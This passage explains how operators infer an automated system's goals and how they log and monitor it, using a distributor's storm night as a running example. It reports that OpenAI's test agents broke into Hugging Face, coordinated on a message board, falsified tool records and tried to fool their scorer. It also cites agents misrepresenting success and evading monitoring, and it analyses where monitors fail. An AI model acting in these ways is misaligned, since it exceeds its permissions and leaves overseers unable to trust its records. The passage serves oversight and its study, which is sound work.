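This method requires a model of the available actions, and the original version makes the strong assumptions that agents act optimally, the outcomes of actions are certain, and everything is visible. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* counts the steps an agent can take before the visible part of its path reveals its goal, and reduces that number by adding sensors. If the distributor's screen leaves out cancelled deliveries, the operator can't identify the goal until step 6 instead of step 5. Adding cancellations to the screen would let the operator identify it at step 5, which would still be too late.

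Inefficient systems are harder to handle because a wasteful action may fit no efficient plan. Under the original assumptions, once an observer has seen more than *w* actions, at most one goal on the list can explain them. If none can, either the list is incomplete or the system is not acting optimally. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren et al.) extends the measure to agents that behave inefficiently, whether on purpose or naively. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) also covers non-optimal agents, such as those that weigh future rewards differently as time passes.

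### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Researchers have used inverse reinforcement learning to examine whether a long enough record of a system's actions would settle what it is planning. This method uses behaviour to work out a reward function, the rule that scores each action or outcome, whereas training normally uses a reward function to produce behaviour.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes every behaviour optimal because no choice is better than any other. They suggest choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a usable answer, but the preference for a wide margin is an assumption the researchers add to the observed behaviour.

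Collecting more data of the same kind may not help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can fit equally well even with infinite data. Suppose that for a whole year, every action that raised the distributor's stock score also got more supplies to hospitals. A reward function that counts products above their targets and one that counts supplies delivered would both fit every choice the system made that year. A second year like the first would not help the operator tell which one the system was following.

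Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward does not change what a system does. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts reward functions into groups whose members a given source of data cannot distinguish. An operator can safely ignore differences within a group if all its members lead to the same actions in every situation the system might meet. The danger comes from reward functions that have led to the same actions every night so far but would lead to different ones in the next storm.

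These results mostly assume that the system pursues its goal well, and the problem gets worse without that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of two hidden parts, a reward function and a planner that turns it into actions. Any reward function can explain any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, however irrational.

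Preferring the simplest explanation of a system's actions does not settle what it is planning. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward. They find that some of the simplest explanations for any behaviour are useless, such as a planner that takes exactly the observed actions whatever the reward is. They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost no complexity. For example, a system that competently keeps hospitals supplied behaves exactly like one that aims to leave them without supplies but always picks the worst way of doing so.

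Nothing in the record rules out that second explanation. Anyone would dismiss it, but only because of an assumption about how systems work. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that people must share many of them to agree about one another's motives. They prove that the useless explanations are among the simplest, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated, and support this with evidence about human biases.

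Some software is easier to interpret than people are. The quantity that a solver minimises is written down, and engineers know how the solver searches. A learned controller is more like a person in this respect. If it keeps too much stock, it may have learned to give too much weight to full shelves, or it may weigh profit correctly but overestimate demand. Correcting the forecast might fix the second fault but not the first.

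Observers may know neither the goals nor the beliefs behind an AI agent's action. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that many combinations of goals and beliefs can lead to identical predictions about a system's behavior, and that there may be no fact about which combination the system has. An agent that cancels a delivery may be trying to raise its score, or it may have wrongly concluded that the supplier's road is closed. Its written reasoning could provide more evidence, but that reasoning also needs checking.

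Armstrong and Mindermann's result is about a system's intent, not its plan, and the plan is what an operator needs to know in order to intervene. They assume an observer who already knows the system's complete policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. Such an observer could predict every order without ever learning the goal, so the result does not prove that the system is unpredictable. An operator, however, has a record of only the situations that have already occurred. Knowing the goal would help fill the gaps, because the operator could work out what the system would probably do in a new situation.

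### What a monitor of actions cannot enforce

A company could try to avoid inferring goals by writing rules and having a program halt the system just before it breaks one. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that if such a program monitors only the steps taken so far, it can enforce only safety properties. These are rules for which every violation shows up after a finite number of steps and cannot be repaired by anything that happens later.

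"Never order more than 5,000 units of a product in one night" is a safety property, because a record of 5,001 units ordered in one night proves a violation. "Every hospital order will eventually arrive" is not a safety property, because a late delivery could always still come, so no finite record can prove a violation. Schneider gives the similar example of a customer who pays for a service. A monitor can block the seller's other actions until the customer receives the service, but it cannot guarantee that the seller provides it.

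Adding a deadline turns the hospital rule into a safety property, but does not make it enforceable. If every order has to arrive within 48 hours, a violation is obvious once that time has passed. But the monitor can only halt the system, which neither delays the deadline nor delivers the order. Schneider makes the same point about rules that limit how many seconds a user may wait for a computer resource.

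Rules about a system's reasons cause a different problem. The rule "Transfer this stock only because of the storm" is partly about what the system would have done under a calm forecast, which the record of its actual behavior doesn't show. Schneider's monitor has no information about alternative runs of the system, just as it has none about future steps. Since a plan includes what the system would do if circumstances changed, a monitor that sees only the actual run cannot fully check the plan.

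The company can often enforce a stricter rule instead, such as a ban on cancelling deliveries to a warehouse that has just sent stock away. This would block the score-raising plan, but it would also block a legitimate cancellation when the supplier's road floods. Whether to accept that drawback is a question about how to limit the system's actions, rather than how to infer its plans.

Schneider's result does not apply to methods that examine the program itself, such as reading the formula behind a base-stock rule. A neural network controller's code is available but much harder to reason about, so testing is usually more practical.

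### Asking what the system would have done

Watching for longer helps when the plans keep producing different actions. If the distributor's system cancels another delivery, and the likelihoods are the same as before, the probability that it is raising its score goes from 14% to 72%. This calculation assumes that the two cancellations are independent given the system's goal, which would be false if the same faulty supplier record had caused both. Waiting also has a drawback, because the operator learns about the system by letting it act.

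Testing a copy of the system avoids this. An engineer can restore the inputs from 02:00, remove the storm from the forecast and see whether the copy still makes the transfer. The engineer can do this before step 3, without moving any trucks.

Suppose that in a replay without the storm, the chance that the system makes a transfer is 5% if it is preparing for bad weather, 80% if it is making room for a discounted order and 90% if it is raising its score. Starting from the original priors, if the system makes no transfer in the replay, the probability of the storm explanation rises to 98% and that of the score explanation falls to about 0.1%. If it still makes the transfer, the probability of the storm explanation falls to 36%, the discount explanation becomes the most likely at 57%, and the score explanation rises to 7%. Either result changes the probabilities, which the system's three actions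 on the real night did not.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch provide theoretical support for this approach. They show that, for agents that usually but not always choose the better option, the ambiguity can be resolved by observing an agent act on the same reward in sufficiently different environments. Observing it under two different discount factors, which set how much weight future rewards get, can also resolve the ambiguity. For the distributor, a different environment could be a simulated month in which roads are closed or a supplier has stopped offering discounts.

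*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer sees everything and can design the environments, and the agent maximises its goal perfectly and carries it over perfectly to new settings. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. Engineers can still learn a good deal from replays, but they should treat the results as evidence about the cases they ran.

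If engineers replay a case with the storm deleted from the forecast but storm warnings left in the traffic data, they create a situation that could never occur, and they may learn little from the system's response. A simulator that gets suppliers' behaviour wrong can make a bad plan look harmless. If the system's answers vary from run to run, engineers should replay the same case perhaps 20 times and count how often the transfer appears. They also have to test the version in use, with the same tools and settings.

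Nobody can replay every combination of inputs, but with a list of candidate goals, engineers can choose cases in which those goals would lead to different actions. An operator could learn a lot from a replay in which actions that raise the score would hurt hospital deliveries, but would probably learn little from one with milder rain.

### Making plans separate sooner

Engineers can also change the task so that the plans diverge before the point of no return. Keren and colleagues do this by removing some of the agent's available actions. In their airport example, one well-placed barrier cuts the worst-case distinctiveness from 4 to 0, because passengers have to head towards their own gate from the start. Their method looks for the smallest change that reduces this number as far as possible without lengthening the shortest route to any goal.

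The distributor could get a similar result by changing the order of the steps. If the system had to confirm or cancel inbound deliveries first, instead of at step 5, the two plans would diverge while the trucks were still in the yard, and the trucks would take the same routes as before.

This solution has a drawback in a supply chain that it doesn't have in the airport example, because outcomes are uncertain and a supplier may fail after the system has confirmed its delivery. Forbidding later changes would make the system less able to respond to a disruption, but allowing them would let a system with a score-raising plan confirm the delivery at step 1 and cancel it at step 5. One compromise is to allow late cancellations but have a person review each one.

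Another approach is to change how the system chooses among workable plans. Research on robots distinguishes predictable behaviour from legible behaviour. Behaviour is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can quickly infer it from the behaviour.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, found in experiments that making a robot's motion more predictable can make its goal harder to infer. If a robot arm is reaching for one of two cups that stand side by side, most people who knew which cup it was heading for would expect a nearly straight path, but for much of the way that path could lead to either cup. A path that curves away from the wrong cup is less efficient and less expected, but it shows sooner where the arm is going.

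To make a storm plan legible, the distributor's system might book the return trip for the 1,500 units before they leave. Booking so early could cost a little more, and an operator who already knew about the storm might find it odd. But if a storm plan includes the booking 60% of the time and a score-raising plan only 2% of the time, seeing the booking multiplies the odds that the system is following the storm plan rather than the score-raising one by 30. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* extends legibility from movement to plans like these by modelling the observer as someone who infers goals from actions. The model can also leave out some actions, as it must when an operator sees only part of what the system does.

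A system that exaggerates its actions to show its intent can confuse the people watching it. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, tested robot movements on people with no experience of the robot. Departing from the expected path made the robot's intent clearer up to a limit, beyond which the movements became confusing and people's confidence that they knew the intent fell significantly. A distributor's system that sent trucks on long detours to signal its purpose would probably confuse its operators in the same way, and would also waste fuel.

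Legibility also works only while the signal is harder to produce under a bad plan than under a good one. If engineers trained the system to make operators think it was preparing for the storm, a score-raising plan might also include the return booking and cancel it later. If the booking were equally common under both plans, operators could not use it to tell them apart. It is safer to make the revealing step a real commitment, for example by having the carrier charge for a cancelled return trip and counting that charge against the score.

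### Are industrial systems predictable enough?

A large share of existing automation is predictable in practice, even if it could in theory have hidden goals. These systems do the same narrow job every night, their operators know how they usually behave, and many follow fixed rules. Even a learned controller may behave consistently for months when demand is stable.

However, predictability has the same weakness as a good track record, because both are based mostly on ordinary nights. Suppose operators write down each night for a year what they expect the system to do, before it acts. They are right on 350 of 355 ordinary nights, and on 4 of 10 nights with a serious disruption. Their accuracy is 97% overall but 40% during disruptions. The manager would be right to call the system predictable, even though the operator would have little idea what it would do in a storm.

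The objection is also weaker for AI agents than for fixed rules. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an engineer who knew everything about a language model's architecture and training data might still be unable to predict how it would respond in different situations. This argument is based on the complexity of these models, not on measurements of any warehouse system, and an agent with a narrow task and few tools may well be easier to predict. The textbook recommends studying the models' behaviour directly, which supports testing them in unusual conditions before relying on them.

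A company that believes its system is predictable can check this fairly cheaply by keeping a record of its operators' predictions. It should score ordinary and disrupted nights separately, and start a new record after every major update. Real disruptions may be too rare to give a clear answer, so much of the sample would have to come from replays of past storms and supplier failures. The operators should also predict what the system would do if the forecast changed, because several different plans could produce the same order tonight, and a correct guess about that order would not show which plan the system has.

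## What logs record and what they leave out

When a system does something its operators did not predict, they usually turn to the log, a stored record of what the system received, did and changed. The distributor's log might contain a single line for the transfer: "02:04, moved 1,500 units from warehouse A to warehouse B, success." Operators can use that line to find the goods, but not to work out why the system moved them or whether it will bring them back.

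### What one record should hold

Suppose the distributor's system is an AI agent that calls a solver to compare possible transfers. A useful record of the 02:04 decision would have eight parts.

| Part of the record | Example | What nobody can tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs seen | 5,200 units in warehouse A; a storm forecast issued at 00:30 | Whether the system chose badly or had bad data |
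| Software and model version | Solver release 4.2; the language model installed on 12 September | Whether a test today uses the software that made the decision |
| Options considered | Move 1,500 units, move 800 or move none | Whether the system rejected a safer option or never considered it |
| Rule or score applied | Lowest expected cost, counting $40 for each unit short | Why moving 1,500 units beat moving 800 |
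| Action | Move 1,500 units from A to B at 05:00 | Exactly what to reverse |
| Permission used | Transfers of up to 2,000 units a night need no approval | Whether someone allowed the action or a check failed |
| Result | 1,480 units arrived at 09:20 | Whether the action worked |
| Link to earlier decisions | Follows the 02:00 order for 4,000 units | Whether harmless-looking actions belong to one plan |

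When a log omits an input, investigators can easily look for the fault in the wrong place. If warehouse A held 2,200 units and someone mistyped the count as 5,200, the solver worked correctly from incorrect data. Engineers who cannot see the mistyped count might spend a week adjusting the solver.

The link to earlier decisions matters most for discovering a plan, such as a transfer followed by a cancelled delivery. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, warn that individually permitted actions can together cause harm, such as by gradually weakening a system's settings. If both of the distributor's records carry the same task number, an operator can find them with one search instead of having to pick them out from thousands of others.

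Some systems cannot fill all of these fields. A neural network controller outputs an order without listing alternatives, so there are no options to log. Engineers could run tests and store the results in that field, provided they label them as tests. An AI agent can list the options it considered, but the model generates that list too, and it may omit whatever determined the choice.

### Healthy machines and bad decisions

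Ordinary software monitoring measures how well the machines are running: processor load, memory, response times and errors. Sharma and Shah, two independent researchers, contrast this with decision lineage, a record of what an agent observed, which action it proposed, whether the rules allowed it, which tool ran and what resulted. Their paper is a design proposal rather than a report on a working product, but the distinction is useful.

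At 02:04 the distributor's dashboard might report a response time of 340 milliseconds, a processor load of 12% and no errors. The figures would look the same whether the system was preparing for the storm or raising its stock score. Operators can use performance data to quickly spot a system that has stopped, but the data reveal much less about one that is smoothly carrying out a harmful plan.

The two kinds of record are still worth connecting, because the explanation for a strange decision can be in the performance data. For example, the agent may have fallen back on yesterday's forecast because the forecasting service timed out at 02:03.

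### What makes a log usable

Sorting records from several machines by timestamp may put them in the wrong order, because the machines' clocks can disagree. Suppose the forecasting server logs a new storm warning at 02:03:58 and the agent logs its transfer at 02:04:00. If the agent's clock runs five seconds fast, the transfer happened at 02:03:55, before the warning, so the warning cannot have caused it. Sharma and Shah therefore ask for sequence numbers that only increase, as well as timestamps. The sequence numbers establish the order of records on one machine. To link records across machines, each record should also include the identifier of the record that triggered it.

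A log also needs protection against alteration, including by the system whose actions it covers. One common method is a hash chain. A hash function, *H*, turns any text into a short code, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. The code for record *n* depends on that record and on the previous code:

*h*(*n*) = *H*(*record n*, *h*(*n* − 1))

If someone edits record 50, its code and every later code change, so the latest code no longer matches a copy stored elsewhere. The separate copy is essential because anyone who could rewrite the whole log could also recalculate every code.

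A hash chain cannot reveal that a record was false from the start. To detect that, the company needs a record from another source, such as the warehouse's own count of departing trucks. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) suggested that both the company running an agent and the providers of its tools could keep logs, since each sees a different part of what the agent does.

How long to keep records depends on how slowly harm appears. Wiener's factory owner needed to look back six months. Chan and colleagues noted that an agent's effects may emerge long after it stops running, and that investigators may have to combine the logs of several agents if one continued another's work. They also reported that Google's "no-logging" option for language models kept logs for 72 hours. If the distributor relied on a provider's copy under those terms, a record made early on Tuesday would be deleted by Friday.

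A record is of little use if nobody can find it. The operator should be able to retrieve every decision that affected a given warehouse, relied on a given forecast or used a given permission. That requires all the programs involved to use consistent field names and identifiers.

Replaying a decision requires the most detailed logs. Engineers need the exact inputs, including every document the agent retrieved and every answer its tools returned, because sources such as a supplier's website may have changed since. They also need the model version, its settings and any program that shortened or filtered the inputs. Sharma and Shah concede that reproducing a language model's reasoning exactly may be impractical. Their narrower aim is to rebuild what the agent could have known and rerun the permission checks on it, which works only to the extent that the stored inputs are complete.

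### What tracing standards capture

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common formats for the records that software produces, so companies do not have to invent all of their own. In its scheme, a trace records the path of one request through several programs. Each step is a span, which has a start time, an end time and a set of named fields.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the agent's identifier and version, the model that responded, the conversation and the amount of text processed. Another field records the random seed, a number that controls the model's random choices. According to the field's description, using the same seed only makes the same result more likely.

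OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* provides eight fields for recording an agent's use of a tool. None records the permission used or the options rejected. The two most informative fields, for the details passed to the tool and the result it returned, are optional, and a company has to switch them on. By default, the conventions also leave out a model's instructions, inputs and outputs.

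With the default settings, the distributor's trace for 02:04 would record that the agent used a tool called something like "transfer stock" and that no error occurred, but not the quantity or the warehouses.

OpenTelemetry's default is sensible because full content is expensive to store, may fall under privacy rules and often needs tighter access controls than performance data. For production systems with a lot of data or sensitive content, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it in the trace. This would suit the distributor, because an investigator could follow the reference to read hospitals' orders, which the technician who watches response times doesn't need to see.

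The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the conventions moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release there as of 21 August. They now include a "plan" operation, which marks a planning step in an agent's work, but Wang cautions that they do not expose a model's private reasoning. A "plan" entry in the distributor's trace could show that the agent spent four seconds planning without showing the operator what it will do on Thursday.

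Frequent revisions can also break searches. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. One change replaced the field for the AI system's name with a field for its provider. An old search would silently miss every record made after such a change, so companies should store the format version with each record and test their searches after an update.

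### What full records cost

Storage is often the smallest expense. Suppose the distributor's system makes 20,000 decisions a night and a full record of each takes 200 kilobytes. That comes to 4 gigabytes a night, or about 1.5 terabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. But at one minute per record, a person would need 333 hours, or nearly 42 eight-hour shifts, to read one night's records.

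More detail can make a log harder to use. Greptime reports that the AI conventions once treated each message in a conversation as a separate event, and that long conversations produced so many events that people struggled to search and connect them. The conventions changed partly for that reason.

Many companies save money by keeping only a sample of their traces. This works for measuring average response times but is a poor way to discover plans. If the distributor keeps a random 10% of traces, and the transfer and the later cancellation are in separate traces, it has only a 1% chance of keeping both. It would do better to keep all records of actions that are hard to undo and sample the rest.

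Privacy is a reason to limit what logs contain and who can read them. A hospital's orders may reveal what it treats and which of its staff placed them. Chan and colleagues noted that an agent's logs may count as personal data under European law, for instance when the agent has access to files about identifiable people. They proposed giving each investigator only the records and detail the task requires. Sharma and Shah suggested that when a company deletes content, it should keep evidence of the deletion, so that a later reader can tell a deliberate removal from a gap. The law may also set a minimum period for keeping some logs.

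### What happened, what caused it and what it was for

Even a complete log is much more useful for answering some questions than others. It is most useful for establishing what happened. The operator can compare the agent's record of the transfer with the warehouse's count and the trucks' positions, and if all three agree, there is little left to dispute.

A log shows that the storm forecast came before the transfer, but not whether the forecast caused it. To learn whether the system would have moved the stock anyway, engineers need to replay the decision without the forecast. A good log supplies the inputs for that replay.

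The system's goal is the hardest thing to determine from a log, because many goals can fit the same record of actions. The log can include the solver's cost formula, but it doesn't show why the agent called the solver with those particular limits or what it would do with the stock afterwards. Adding a "reason" field would not settle this, because the system itself would have to fill it in.

The operator could also ask the agent for its reasons the next morning. The agent would write its answer from whatever it had stored about the night. Unless the company had saved the model's internal calculations from 02:04, the agent would have to infer its reasons from those records, much as a colleague reading the log would. It might answer "because of the storm" whether the storm decided the matter or was only the obvious explanation for a transfer that followed a storm forecast, and the operator could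 not tell which from the answer alone. If the vendor had updated the model overnight, the answer would come from a different model than the one that made the decision.

Engineers can check for this kind of reconstruction by giving the agent an edited log in which a supplier's discount replaces the storm forecast, then asking again about the same transfer. If the agent now cites the discount, its explanation comes from reading the log.

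A reconstructed explanation may still be right, and it gives engineers a hypothesis to test in a replay. Reasoning the agent wrote before it acted is usually better evidence, because knowledge of the outcome cannot have shaped it. That reasoning may also be incomplete.

### Records without understanding at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not intended this. Its staff had seen warning signs for weeks, and some had worked out what the agents were doing.

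OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives a timeline. In late May, an internal team noticed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Another alert followed an outage in early July, and the company shut down the affected service. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the agents' communication. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the break-in began on 11 July.

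The advice on 27 June looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked that day. An evaluation of hacking skills produces suspicious activity even when it goes as intended, so although the responders knew what had happened, they could not tell from the records whether the agents would stay within the test.

Outside investigators later had far more evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

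Their records had several of the faults that make a log hard to use:

- The transcripts did not give the times of individual actions. OpenAI said it could not feasibly recover them with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times.
- Most transcripts had small gaps, partly because the agents' working environments had been reset.
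- The investigators could not question or rerun the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it also ruled out replays.

The records were not entirely reliable either. METR found that the agents had falsified tool activity in about 7% of the transcripts. All the falsifications it found were in small tests, but it could not rule out larger ones that it had missed. OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to manipulate such records, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different attempts or different logs.

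The volume of text was a greater obstacle. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. Even if each transcript had been only a million tokens long, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 65,000 hours to read them all.

METR therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, at an estimated cost of $400,000 in computing credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were themselves hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In one case, METR judged that an agent's analysis had played down deceptive behaviour, but a second agent that reviewed the case suggested that the analysis had made the behaviour sound too serious.

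People misread the records too. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the messages, and the investigators thought it was a stage of a project. They learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

The evidence about causes was fairly strong. OpenAI found 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, which suggests that impossible tasks drove agents to look for other ways to pass. When OpenAI gave a model the instructions and surrounding software that customers normally get, the model's tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100. That result was preliminary, but because OpenAI changed the conditions, it is better evidence of a cause than any sequence of events in a log.

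The agents' aim remained less certain, even with their written reasoning available. OpenAI describes the break-in as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be seeking information about how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents believed the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, although OpenAI had not set up such a check. A list of their actions would not have revealed that mistaken belief. The difference between the accounts matters for prediction, because an agent looking for answers might stop once it had them, while one trying to fool the scorer might go on to tamper with its own records.

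OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It claims that its current system would have caught the initial activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since METR found many agents openly discussing their plans. But OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate, and it had already studied the incident closely when it made the claim. A monitor that can detect this incident may miss a different one, or raise so many false alarms that staff dismiss a real one.

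The response rules have also changed. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, if the on-call teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, uncertainty would be a reason to pause. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The 30 minutes begin only when a monitor flags the activity, so the target does not limit how long dangerous activity can go undetected.

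## Alarms and live monitoring

A monitor is a person or program that watches a running system and raises an alert. At OpenAI, the alert starts the 30-minute clock. At the distributor, a program might read the stock of each product every minute. It compares this reading, called the signal, with a threshold, say 1,000 units, and sends an alert if the stock is lower. An operator then has to notice the alert, work out what is wrong and act.

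Any of these stages can fail. A sensor may misreport the stock level, or the threshold may be too low to give useful warning. The alert may go to an inbox that nobody reads. An operator who reads it promptly may still choose the wrong remedy.

The stages also take time. Suppose the system books a transfer at 02:04 and the trucks leave at 05:00. The monitor runs every 30 minutes, the operator is busy for an hour when the alert arrives, and investigating and phoning the warehouse takes another 45 minutes. The call could then come as late as 04:19, which is early enough to hold the trucks but would be too late if they left at 04:00.

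### Deciding what counts as suspicious

The simplest threshold is a fixed limit, such as an alert for any transfer above 2,000 units. It needs no past data, so it works from the first night, and operators know why it fired. But a signal that hovers around the limit can trigger it repeatedly. If stock keeps moving between 998 and 1,002 units, an alarm set to go off below 1,000 will sound every few minutes. Control engineers call this a chattering alarm and usually fix it with a deadband, so that the alarm starts below 1,000 units but stops only when stock is back above, for example, 1,050.

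Anomaly detection compares each action with the system's past behaviour. A basic version calculates

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *x* is tonight's figure, *μ* is the past average and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the figure usually varies. If transfers average 1,200 units with a standard deviation of 300, a transfer of 1,500 has a *z* of 1. With a threshold of 3, the detector would raise an alert only above 2,100 units. This method can catch things for which nobody wrote a specific limit. For example, an order for 900 units of a product that the distributor normally buys 50 at a time would pass a general limit of 5,000, but it would stand out against that product's history.

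However, unusual actions are often right. A real storm calls for unusual orders, so the detector would raise the most alerts on the night when operators are busiest. Harmful actions can also be common. If the system has been raising its stock score for months, those months are part of the average, so another night of it looks normal. A detector that recalculates its average from the last 30 nights may miss a slow change for the same reason.

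Other programs judge whole sequences of actions. Some apply rules about combinations of steps, and others use a language model to read the record so far and assess what the actions are leading to. This can matter in the example of the distributor's night. Suppose warehouse A holds 5,200 units and is due to receive another 1,400, and hospitals are expected to order 4,500 from it this week. The 4,000 units that the system orders at 02:00 are for other warehouses.

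| Action | Fixed limit | Usual figure (average ± standard deviation) | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 4,000 units | 5,000 | 3,400 ± 500 | 1.2 |
| Move 1,500 units out of warehouse A | 2,000 | 1,200 ± 300 | 1.0 |
| Reroute six trucks | 10 | 5 ± 2 | 0.5 |
| Cancel a delivery of 1,400 units to warehouse A | 3,000 | 1,000 ± 400 | 1.0 |

Every step passes both tests. The transfer alone would be harmless, because warehouse A would still have 5,100 units after the delivery. Cancelling the delivery alone would also be harmless, because the warehouse already holds 5,200. Together they leave 3,700 units to meet orders for 4,500, so hospitals are 800 units short.

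A program that adds up the effects on warehouse A would raise an alert as soon as the system cancelled the delivery. If that happens at 02:30, the operator has until the trucks leave at 05:00 to hold them.

A fixed limit on projected stock would have caught this plan too. If an engineer thinks of a harmful combination in advance, they can often turn it into a simple signal, which is cheaper and easier to test than a language model's judgement. The reason to use a language model is that it might catch combinations nobody thought of, but its judgement is hardest to test on those.

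### Ten bad decisions in 10,000

Two numbers describe how accurate a monitor is. The true positive rate is the share of bad cases it flags, and the true negative rate is the share of good cases it does not flag.

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 decisions a day, of which 10 are bad. Its true positive rate is 90%, so it flags 9 of the bad decisions and misses one. Its true negative rate is 99%, so it also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,990 good ones, or about 100. The operator gets about 109 alerts, of which only 9 (8%) are real. Reviewing them all at five minutes each takes just over nine hours.

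The share of alerts that are real depends on the base rate, *b*, which is the share of all decisions that are bad:

share real = (*TPR* × *b*) / (*TPR* × *b* + (1 − *TNR*) × (1 − *b*))

Here *TPR* and *TNR* are the true positive and true negative rates. When *b* is only 0.001, good decisions are so numerous that a small error rate among them produces far more false alerts than real ones. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only 9 of the 9,990 good decisions, a true negative rate of about 99.91%.

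The same monitor's alerts are much more often real where bad cases are more common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. In about 2% of them, an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it evaded monitoring. If 2% of 10,000 sessions were bad, the monitor would flag 180 of those 200 and 98 of the good ones, so 65% of its alerts would be real. That figure doesn't carry over to a monitor that checks each action separately, because a session can contain hundreds of actions and the base rate per action is much lower.

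Many monitors give each decision a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad decisions but produces more false alarms. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | True positive rate | True negative rate | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 95% | 509 | 9.9 | 42 hours |
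| Middle | 90% | 99% | 109 | 9 | 9 hours |
| High | 60% | 99.9% | 16 | 6 | 1.3 hours |

With unlimited reviewers, the low threshold catches the most bad decisions because it is the most sensitive. But one operator can review only 96 alerts in an eight-hour shift. If the operator reviews them in random order, they catch about 2 bad decisions at the low threshold, about 8 at the middle one and 6 at the high one. Reviewing the highest-scoring alerts first would recover most of the loss, but the operator would have to wait until all the alerts had come in, and an alert about trucks that leave in an hour can't wait that long.

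The true positive rate is hard to measure, because the cases a monitor misses are not among its alerts. At the middle threshold, one bad decision is hidden among 9,891 that the monitor passed. An operator who checks 100 of those at random has about a 1% chance of finding it. Companies can instead plant bad cases or replay old ones, but this tests the monitor only on problems that somebody already knows.

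### When the alarms come all at once

A total of 109 alerts a day averages between four and five an hour, but alarms in real emergencies tend to come in bursts, as refinery operators have long experienced.

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists among the causes a control valve that was shut while the control system indicated that it was open. The displays gave operators no overview of the process, and the excessive number of alarms made their response less effective. According to HSE's later guidance sheet, *Better Alarm Handling*, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, an average of one every 2.4 seconds.

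The alarms were supposed to help operators see that something was badly wrong, but there were too many to read. Fewer alarms might not have prevented the accident, since the regulator also blames poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a body for companies that run industrial plants, published its alarm guide in 1999 and says the regulator contributed to it. The guide is now in its fourth edition, which adds material on remote sites, according to PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024). An American standard, ISA-18.2, appeared in 2009. It was the basis for an international standard, IEC 62682, in 2014, according to the vendor paper *Demystifying Alarm Management Standards*. Process Engineering's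 *Less equals more plant safety and efficiency* attributes the American standard to the link between poor alarm management and accidents, including Milford Haven.

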